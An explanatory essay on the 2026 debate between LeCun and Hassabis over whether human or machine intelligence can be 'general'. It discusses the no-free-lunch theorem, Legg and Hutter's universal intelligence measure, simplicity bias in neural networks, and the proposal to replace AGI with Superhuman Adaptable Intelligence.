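Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that they are not confusing general with universal intelligence, because they think people have neither. They argue that even if a brain could compute anything in principle, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

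Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise two common reasons for calling people general. One is that an average educated adult can do many kinds of things, including planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in any given task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both circular, because each defines generality by what people can do and then uses people as the model of it. They agree that people are remarkably good at adapting, but only within the range of tasks people evolved for. Many animals can do things people cannot do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

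This criticism works against anyone who defines generality as human ability, but it does not rule out comparing people with animals or machines to see which can learn more kinds of things.

### Generality as a matter of degree

In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are best known for warning that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, make that comparison. They point out that a peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although evolution did not prepare them to do either.

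Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people cannot learn everything, and conclude that generality comes in degrees. They too use chess as an example. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play any other board game. The algorithms behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could also learn chess and Atari video games. They were more general than Deep Blue, but they could not fetch milk from a shop.

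Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. They imagine two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office and the shops, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to new places and avoid traffic at rush hour.

If generality comes in degrees, LeCun's chess example shows only that human generality has limits. In 2019, LeCun began a comparison himself, saying that people are "only slightly more general than" something, but Fridman interrupted him before he could name it.

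Comparing how general two systems are is easy when one can do everything the other can and more. For example, a method that can learn both chess and Go is more general than an otherwise similar one that can learn only chess. Comparing people with bats is harder, because people cannot navigate by echoes as bats do and bats cannot do algebra. As with Chollet's measure, the ranking depends on the choice and weighting of tasks. People rank far above bats if the list consists of tasks that people care about. If every possible problem counts equally, even the difference between a person and a mouse might be negligible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that they cannot measure challenges and environments well enough to define it formally.

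### What remains if they drop the word

Much of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He thinks people really mean human-level AI when they say AGI, and says "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

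Hassabis defines AGI in almost the same terms. In an interview that Versolexis transcribes, he describes it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He chose this standard because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible. LeCun therefore expects machines that would meet Hassabis's definition, but he would not call them general.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had interpreted LeCun's complaint similarly before the exchange. He thought LeCun could reasonably object only to the terminology, by saying that AGI is a misleading term and that he prefers "human-level AI". Byrnes did not find this objection absurd, though he thought AGI might be the least bad term available.

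The verbal disagreement is over which kind of ability to call "general", so LeCun and Hassabis could still have it if they agreed on everything a person or a machine can do. Hassabis applies the word to what a system could learn in principle, with enough time, memory and data. LeCun judges a system by what it can do under real limits and compares that with all possible problems, so no finite system could qualify.

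Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the choice of word still matters, because a whole field calls its goal AGI. Researchers who believe people are general may aim only to imitate them and neglect useful tasks that people cannot do. They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which means fast learning that comes to exceed humans on useful tasks. The warning is reasonable, but Hassabis's definition sets a minimum that researchers are free to exceed. His own company built programs that play Go better than any person.

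### How far language models can go

LeCun and Hassabis would disagree about language models whatever terms they used. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun argues that text is comparatively easy to predict because the number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. A model cannot do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the fine detail in a video is unpredictable.

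LeCun's solution is for AI systems to ignore the details they cannot predict, as scientists do. Scientists can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without knowing where any molecule is. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one part of a system to produce a simplified description of what it observes and another part to make predictions within that description. The main difficulty is that the system can make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same description.

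He wants such systems to learn a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A system could then plan, much as Beth does with her map, by searching for a series of actions that leads to its goal, even in a situation it has never faced.

According to LeCun, a pure language model cannot plan like this, so its developers have to train it for every situation it may encounter. They can pay experts to answer common questions, but there will always be rarer questions outside the training data. When a user asks one, he says, a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

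This is a claim about generalisation, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against it. Language models learned the rules of unfamiliar games as they played. In the Schema harness, they wrote programs to predict the effects of their actions. These programs are world models in LeCun's sense, though the games are far simpler than a kitchen. LeCun's case is stronger for the physical world, where robots in 2026 still did poorly with objects unlike those in their training.

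LeCun might reply that a model in a harness is no longer a pure language model. He already says this of systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. If a system stops counting as a language model whenever something useful is added, the claim that language models will fall short becomes very hard to refute.

### Their positions through 2026

In January 2026, LeCun and Hassabis both spoke in Davos during the World Economic Forum, and both doubted that existing language models were enough. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and thought AGI might take one or two more breakthroughs. The missing abilities included learning from a few examples, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. They also included continual learning,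 which he said "has not been cracked yet" in an interview published by CMSWire. Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. To meet his standard for creativity, an AI would have to produce breakthrough conjectures of its own as well as prove existing ones.

LeCun went further in Davos and said that training language models would never lead to human-level intelligence. He pointed out that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, yet there were still no domestic robots.

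Hassabis rejected this pessimism in a Bloomberg interview on 20 January. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he called it "clearly wrong" to say that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, are a dead end. He expects one or two further breakthroughs, and transformers could still be part of the solution, whereas LeCun wants a completely different approach. Their research still overlaps, because Google DeepMind also works on world models, in a project called Genie.

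Hassabis became more confident during the year. In the Bloomberg interview he had called Musk's talk of a singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, "very premature". But at Google's I/O conference he said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity" and that AGI was possible within five years (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). In August he called AGI "close at hand" (ANI, *Alphabet AI Shakeup*, 2026). In October the Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years.

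LeCun's position hardly changed. Around the time of the I/O conference, he argued that current language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training. He quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, took a position between LeCun's and Hassabis's. He said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

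*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July LeCun was still describing language models as a dead end. In an interview on 1 October, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He had argued in the December podcast that an intelligent system need not want to dominate anyone, so his optimism does not depend only on his doubts about language models.

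Each man has an organisation that pursues his view. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing world models. Its chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, also opposes the term AGI and says the company does not chase labels. *AI 術語定義掀論戰* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese outlet yam News, suggests this stance may also be a strategy to present AMI Labs as a science-first alternative to its competitors. It also quotes an anonymous researcher as saying that, to venture capitalists, AGI means anything that gets their company a $10 billion valuation.

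Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He remains its chair and is now also chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In September, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and has Hassabis, Legg and Manyika as directors. Its launch essay defines AGI as AI with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). According to the essay, current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but developers will soon close the gaps. Legg nevertheless told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI had arrived.

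Hassabis's October forecast will be wrong if no system has the full range of human cognitive abilities by the end of 2029. LeCun's claim that language models will never reach human-level intelligence has no deadline, so only a human-level system that he accepts as a language model could prove him wrong.

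## Does the no-free-lunch theorem rule out a general learner?

LeCun judges human ability against the set of all possible problems. The no-free-lunch theorem says that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over that same set. Goldfeder and colleagues cite it against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. The theorem is correct, but it gives every problem equal weight, and almost all possible problems have no pattern to learn.

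### The theorem in a small case

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the version that concerns learning from examples. Suppose that each input is a string of three bits and that a rule assigns yes or no to every input. There are eight inputs and therefore 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A learner sees six of the answers: no for 000, 001, 010 and 011, and yes for 100 and 101. Four of the 256 rules fit these answers, because each of the two unseen inputs, 110 and 111, could be yes or no. The obvious guess is that the answer is yes whenever the first bit is 1, which would make both of them yes. The table shows how many of the two unseen answers three learners get right under each of the four rules.

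| True answers for 110 and 111 | Learner predicts yes, yes | Learner predicts no, no | Learner predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No, no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all 256 rules are equally likely, the eight answers are like eight independent coin flips, so knowing six of them reveals nothing about the other two. Every learner therefore averages one right answer on those two, the same as guessing by coin flip. The theorem considers only unseen inputs because any learner with a memory can repeat answers it has already been given.

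The tie disappears if some rules are more likely than others. Suppose that "yes, yes" has a probability of one half and the other three rules have one sixth each. The learner that predicts "yes, yes" averages 1.33 right answers, and the one that predicts "no, no" averages 0.67. If "no, no" were the likely rule, their scores would be reversed. Uneven probabilities therefore help a learner only if its preferences match the problems that are common in its world.

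Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, in which a program tries options one after another to find the best. Averaged over all possible ways of scoring the options, a program that moves towards higher scores is no better at finding the highest score than one that moves towards lower scores.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares two scientists who run the same tests of several learning methods on held-back data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. They do equally well on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible problems, giving each problem equal weight. Wolpert uses this uniform average as a mathematical tool to show that every successful method depends on some assumption about the problems it is applied to. He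 does not believe that all problems are equally likely, or recommend choosing the worst method.

The theorem is compatible with the standard bound on the generalisation gap, which holds for any distribution. With a million candidate rules and 10,000 examples, test error should lie within about 3 percentage points of training error. If the true answers are random, each candidate gets about half of all cases wrong, so the bound implies that even the best-fitting candidate will almost certainly get at least 47% of the training examples wrong. The bound limits the chance of a large gap between training and test error, but it does not guarantee that any candidate will fit the training examples well. If one did fit random answers by chance, it would still get half of the unseen cases wrong on average.

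Another version of the theorem involves no averaging. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a proof that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly, although another learner would do perfectly. This rules out a learner that succeeds at everything, but the task a given learner fails could be a random table of answers that nobody would want to learn.

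### LeCun's counting argument

In his reply to Hassabis on X, LeCun used a similar count to argue that human vision is specialised. If each of the optic nerve's million or so fibres is either on or off, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is present, assigns an answer to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks, just as three bits gave 2^(2^3) = 256 rules.

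LeCun then estimated how many of these functions a brain could encode. He assumed that it has 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. On these assumptions, describing all the synapses takes at most 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so they can encode at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) functions, a tiny fraction of the total.

The argument proves that a brain can represent almost none of the possible functions. The share would still be practically zero if each synapse held a million times as much information. But the same is true of any physical system. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could represent at most 2^(10^80) functions, which is also a negligible share. Counting functions therefore cannot show that people are specialised compared with anything that could exist.

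It also does not show that the missing functions matter. Two functions count as different even if they disagree only about a pattern that no eye will ever receive. An eye that sent 100 new patterns every second for a century would send about 300 billion, a number with only 12 digits.

LeCun says that most of the missing functions look random to people because they are too complicated for human minds, which fits his argument that people cannot see their own blind spots. But most of these functions would look random to any mind, because there are too few short programs to describe them. Goldblum and colleagues cite a standard result that at most about one string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A typical function has no description much shorter than a full list of its answers, so the answers a learner has seen do not help it work out the rest.

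To show that human blind spots matter, LeCun would need examples of functions with a pattern that people cannot learn. Such functions probably exist. For example, a good cipher uses a short key to produce output that nobody without the key can feasibly tell from noise. But this example depends on how hard a function is to learn, which a count of functions does not measure.

### Computing something and learning it

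Hassabis replied to LeCun that brains and foundation models (large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks) are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of instructions. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of the other machine. A universal machine therefore needs only a new program for each new task, not new wiring. Similarly, a person can follow instructions for a calculation that no human brain evolved to do.

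This is a good answer to the idea that a brain can do only what its wiring already encodes. But a finite system is still limited, because N bits of instructions and notes can specify at most 2^N functions, so the argument depends on the endless tape. LeCun conceded in his post that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said they would be horribly inefficient at most of them. At one step per second, a person would need about 32 years for a billion steps, which take an ordinary processor about a second.

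Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input and can take in only a limited amount of text, so it is not a universal Turing machine even when it writes out its reasoning. A harness that lets the model save files gives it more memory, much as paper does for a person.

Being able to run a program is also different from being able to discover it. For example, suppose a lock opens for only one string of 100 bits. Anyone who knows the code can apply the rule "open if the input matches the code" by hand in a few minutes. A learner who doesn't know the code has to find it by trial, and the lock stays shut on nearly every trial. There are 2^100 possible codes, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

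In theory, a learner could find any computable rule by going through all possible programs, starting with the shortest, and keeping those that fit the data. But the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of length, so the search quickly becomes impractical. Hassabis says that a general system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Because he sets no limit on these resources, an ordinary computer running the exhaustive search would also count as general. His example of the Boeing 747 is better evidence that people are general, because it shows what they have learned with limited time and memory.

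### Universal intelligence

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, developed the second idea into a formal measure of how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments. In each environment, the agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards. Its universal intelligence is

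Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments μ of [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ]

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that it can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of quantity that Chollet calls H. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has a weight of about one billionth. The same reward therefore adds about a million times as much to the score in the simpler environment.

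Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. If all possible continuations count equally, 58 is as good a guess as 10, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights make 10 a much better guess.

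The no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not make all agents equal on this measure. IBM's Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess. A simple program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best ones would score higher. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the human brain is set up to process signals from the human senses, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. On this point they are closer to LeCun than to Hassabis.

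Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in every computable environment. This is a fair objection to treating a near-perfect score as an engineering goal, but it does not make the measure incoherent, since one agent can score higher than another without doing well everywhere. They also say that the definition emphasises ability over adaptability. However, an agent that learns quickly collects more reward, and Legg and Hutter say that their measure tests how fast an agent learns from data.

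Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K, like Chollet's H, is uncomputable. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is uncomputable too. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating scores by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they describe the original as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

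A deeper problem is that K, like H, depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the machine can change which environments count as simple. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine itself was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be without that restriction.

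In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or nothing. An oddly designed reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. Leike and Hutter used a similar method to build a machine on which an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible. They also give a case in which AIXI scores close to the minimum because its reference machine differs from the one the measure uses.

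*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an earlier proof that, for any single environment, one can choose a machine that makes that environment almost completely determine every agent's score. If someone chose chess as the environment, Deep Blue would score near the top.

Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural one. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore has the same problem that Chollet has in choosing tasks and weights, because the choice of reference machine sets its weights.

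### How much structure do real problems have?

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real problems are far from uniformly random. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using neural networks to compress the answers in real datasets. If a network predicts the answers well, a program can store them by recording the network and its mistakes. Random yes-or-no answers need about one bit each. If a program could store 10,000 answers in 5,000 bits, the chance of random answers compressing that far would be less than 1 in 2^4,998.

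For most of the data tables tested, and for two standard collections of labelled images, the compressed answers took up far less space than random answers would have, even counting the network and the decompression code. The answers therefore had patterns that a network could find.

They then tested whether a network designed for one kind of data could learn another. They took tables of data on subjects like flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They gave these images to convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs and detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. In these images, whether two pixels were neighbours had no meaning. The networks still predicted the answers well, and a bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

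Language models also assign higher probability to simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it, and larger versions of the model had a stronger bias toward simple sequences. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters were much more likely to produce repetitive strings of bits than irregular ones, so part of the bias comes from the network's design rather than its training data.

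Andrew Gordon Wilson, who also worked on the experiments, uses these results in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) to explain how one learner can suit many problems. He recommends a "soft" preference for simple rules, in which the learner can represent very complicated rules but uses them only when simpler ones do not fit. For example, a formula for fitting a curve to data can include high powers of x but impose larger penalties on them. If the points lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is a straight line. If they follow a complicated curve, enough data will outweigh the penalties.

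Wilson supports this approach with a bound that does not depend on the number of possible rules. Before seeing the data, one gives each rule a weight P, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln 1/P + ln 1/δ) / 2N )

where N is again the number of examples. If a rule that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of 2^−100, then with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence its margin is 6 percentage points. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the margin is 59 points, which is useless. A learner can thus consider infinitely many rules and still have a good guarantee if a simple one fits. Wilson reports that a bound of this type limits the error of one image classifier with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

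The history of the field also supports Wilson. Engineers once designed features by hand for each kind of data, then used different types of network for images and text, and now use transformers for almost everything. He notes that language models trained only to continue text can forecast series of numbers about as well as some models built for that purpose.

Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a program can choose among specialised methods automatically. If it chooses reliably, the program and its methods together make a more general learner. The researchers calculate that if a program tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples, the best-scoring model's error on new cases will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. In a smaller demonstration, they combined an image network that does well on small datasets with one that does well on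 large datasets, and added a penalty that favours the first. The combination did well on both kinds of dataset.

### Is simplicity enough?

Wolpert does not accept that the existence of structure in problems is enough to answer the theorem. He and Macready argued in 1997 that it does not justify a particular method, because someone has to know what the structure is and choose a method that exploits it. In 2020 he added that replies based on program length simply assume that short programs are more likely.

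Wolpert is right as a matter of logic. A preference for simplicity has worked so far, but concluding that it will keep working assumes that the future will resemble the past. David Hume raised this problem about all learning from experience in the eighteenth century, and it applies to people and science as much as to AI. But Goldblum and colleagues go beyond assuming a preference for short programs and show that real datasets contain patterns that existing networks can find. This is good evidence, though not proof, for using those networks on similar problems.

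Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) offer a different way to reconcile the theorem with successful learning. They argue that many standard algorithms learn from both data and a model supplied by the user, which expresses assumptions about the problem. The algorithm can be general, and one can justify it relative to whatever model the user supplies. On this view, a general learner can rely on assumptions, as long as it can work with different ones.

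LeCun could still object to the choice of datasets. People usually collected them because they expected to find something worth predicting, so the results do not show that every part of nature has patterns that people or neural networks can learn. This objection matters if "general" means able to understand everything that has a pattern, but much less if the goal is an AI system that can learn the things people find useful.

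A preference for simplicity can also mislead a learner when conditions change. The colour rule for telling oranges from avocados is simpler than one based on shape and skin, so a learner that prefers simple rules will choose it and then misclassify unripe green oranges. Wilson's bound does not rule out this error because, like the standard bound, it does not cover out-of-distribution cases.

### What the theorem leaves open

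The theorem rules out a learner that does better than chance on average when every possible problem counts equally. The version without averages also rules out a learner that succeeds at every possible task. If "general" means either of these, LeCun is right that no person or machine can be general.

The theorem does not rule out a single system that learns everything people can learn, or much more. People are subject to it too, and they still learn languages, trades and sciences. The theorem also does not favour specialists, because a specialised learner averages 50% over all possible problems too. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore need further arguments about limited resources to recommend specialised systems.

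Hassabis's kind of generality therefore remains possible, but neither the theorem nor Turing's universal machine shows how much a real system can learn with a reasonable amount of data, time and computing. Researchers can find out only by testing systems on new problems and measuring how much of each they need.

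## Is fast specialisation a better goal than general ability?

The no-free-lunch theorem does not favour specialists, so the case for them needs other arguments. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues offered several in February 2026, when they proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) to replace AGI as the field's goal. An SAI system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. It would not have to be good at everything at once.

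Whether fast specialisation is a better goal than general ability depends largely on how much learning one skill helps with others. If skills carry over widely, a general system gets much of its breadth with little extra training. If they hardly carry over, developers have to train each skill separately and should choose the ones they need most.

### How the proposal works

Goldfeder and colleagues would measure SAI by how fast a system acquires new skills. They prefer this to a checklist of abilities because the number of possible skills is unlimited, so nobody could test them all. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to their own, but refuse to call such a system general and reject human intelligence as the standard.

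Speed is easier to measure than Chollet's efficiency, but it leaves out much of what he wanted to control. Suppose one system learns to predict the shapes of proteins in a day because its developers spent months training it on related biology. Another takes a week but started with no training in biology. The first is seven times as fast, though it may be the worse learner. The result also depends on whether testers count hours, examples or energy, since extra chips can reduce the hours needed without reducing the number of examples. Goldfeder and colleagues mention realistic limits on resources but do not specify them.

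They also leave "utility" undefined. They included the word to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, and mention economic value and the agreement of society as possible meanings. They think the choice makes little difference to their argument. Their formal definition does apply utility only to tasks beyond human ability. For tasks people can do, it requires that the system can beat people at any of them, however trivial. But the paper's summary is narrower and covers only "anything important that we can do", which makes the whole definition depend on what is important.

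Even under the formal definition, combining a system's speeds on many tasks into one score requires deciding how much each task matters. A system that quickly learns to trade shares but slowly learns to diagnose rare diseases might score well if utility means revenue and badly if it means lives saved. Developers face the same choice when they decide which specialists to build, so the practical advice depends on a definition of utility, even though the general idea of fast learning does not.

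Goldfeder and colleagues also favour self-supervised learning, a method in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts of the data from others. They argue that a system needs broad background knowledge to specialise in many different things, and that people can label only a small share of the world's data. They also favour world models, the approach LeCun's company is pursuing.

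Language models fit the first preference, because they learn from text in this way. Goldfeder and colleagues object that language models' errors accumulate over a long output, as they may have done on the Tower of Hanoi. Their argument assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. A model that can run code and check its work avoids some of this problem, as it did in the hidden-rule tests of Koplow and colleagues. The definition of SAI requires no particular design, so a language model that learned fast enough would qualify.

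### The case for specialists

The main argument for specialists is that resources are finite. A system that spends all its computing on one task should do better at it than a system that divides the same amount among many. This is certainly true if the tasks have nothing in common, but it may not be if learning one task helps with the others.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and ten tasks that all require the same background knowledge, which takes 60 units to learn. A specialist in one task can use the other 40 units to learn that task. A general system has only 4 units left for each task, so the specialist will probably do better at its own. But a developer who wants all ten tasks done is better off with the general system, because ten separate specialists would get only 10 units each, too little even to learn the background. Language model developers share background learning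 in a similar way when they pretrain a model once and then adapt it to different uses.

Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another, because the training changes parameters that both tasks use. Researchers call this negative transfer. Some large models reduce the problem by sending each piece of input to a few of many internal "experts", each with its own parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues interpret this design as an admission that specialisation works better. The success of these models does support using specialised parts, but each model is still a single system that handles many tasks, so this doesn't show that the whole system should be narrow.

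Goldfeder and colleagues' leading example of a specialist is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed and trained to predict the shapes of proteins. It greatly improved on earlier methods. They doubt that a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry could match a protein specialist, unless it specialised internally. That exception makes the prediction hard to refute, because they could attribute any general system's success to specialisation inside it.

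General systems have also overtaken specialised ones. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), early large language models, trained to predict text from the web, did better than specialised models at many language tasks. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the specialised Tiny Recursive Model does remarkably well for its size, but the best large general models score far higher. Training on similar puzzles probably helped the large models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of generality.

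*One for All* (2026) tested whether a model trained on one simulated robot-arm task could do others. The models did well on four tasks that involved placing or sliding objects, including one with a wall in the way, but failed at pressing a button. The four successful tasks suited the same mathematical setting for judging how similar two situations are, while button-pressing needed a very different one. The result supports the idea that skills carry over when tasks share a structure, but it does not show whether a separate model for each task would have done better.

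Goldfeder and colleagues accept the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that use more computing tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They expect that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but they still think such a system should concentrate on proteins. They do not consider generality bad in itself. For science and medicine, they recommend building the best specialist systems and combining them where necessary. A language model that could use AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape would fit this advice, yet many people would call the combination a general system.

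### A broad learner with narrow products

Chollet distinguishes between a learner and the skill programs it produces. For SAI, the skill programs can be narrow, with one for proteins and another for laundry, but the learner has to be extremely broad, because it must be able to beat people at any task they can do and learn other tasks as well. In this respect SAI covers more than Hassabis's definition of AGI, which refers only to cognitive abilities.

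The proposal differs more from definitions based on what a system can already do. One system might do a thousand jobs adequately but be unable to learn another, while a second can do none of them at first but can master any of them in a week. Someone who defines AGI by the work a system can do now would choose the first, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues would choose the second. Hassabis would probably not accept the first as AGI either, since he lists continual learning among the abilities that current systems lack.

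Ilya Sutskever, who leads Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar view by another route. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that a human being "is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He believes the term AGI arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else. He compared the system he envisages to a very bright 15-year-old who is eager to train as a programmer or a doctor. He agreed with Patel's summary of it as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. Sutskever called this superintelligence, LeCun would call it SAI, and Hassabis could reasonably call it general.

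The remaining disagreement is about how to build such a system and whether it should do many jobs itself or produce a separate specialist for each.

In Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Eric Siegel, who runs a machine-learning company, welcomed most of the proposal. He liked the emphasis on adaptation, which gives projects something definite to measure, but objected that the words "superhuman" and "intelligence" preserve the hype around AGI. In his view, the new term lets LeCun, whose start-up had just raised $1 billion, avoid the incoherence of AGI while still appealing to investors. This criticism of the name and its uses does not affect the argument for specialists. Siegel also describes SAI as a return to narrow AI. That fits the programs for individual skills but not the system that learns those skills, because a chess program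 that can learn nothing else would not meet the definition of SAI.

### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

Developers train language models heavily on mathematics, partly because a computer can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested over 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. The models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment.

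They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by different methods. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions that a larger model had written. Another learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the answer was right. The table gives percentage scores on some of the tests.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
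|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods made the model better at mathematics, science and planning. Imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, whereas reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much less than imitation did. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened reasoning without disturbing the model's other abilities.

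Some of the large gains may come from learning the required answer format. A model that starts at 10% may know many of the answers but present them in a form that the marking program rejects. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested them on ordinary mathematics problems. The score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. Much of the original model's low score came from ignoring the required answer format, which imitation taught it to follow. The paper therefore attributes the real transfer to reinforcement learning, which added the last 10 points.

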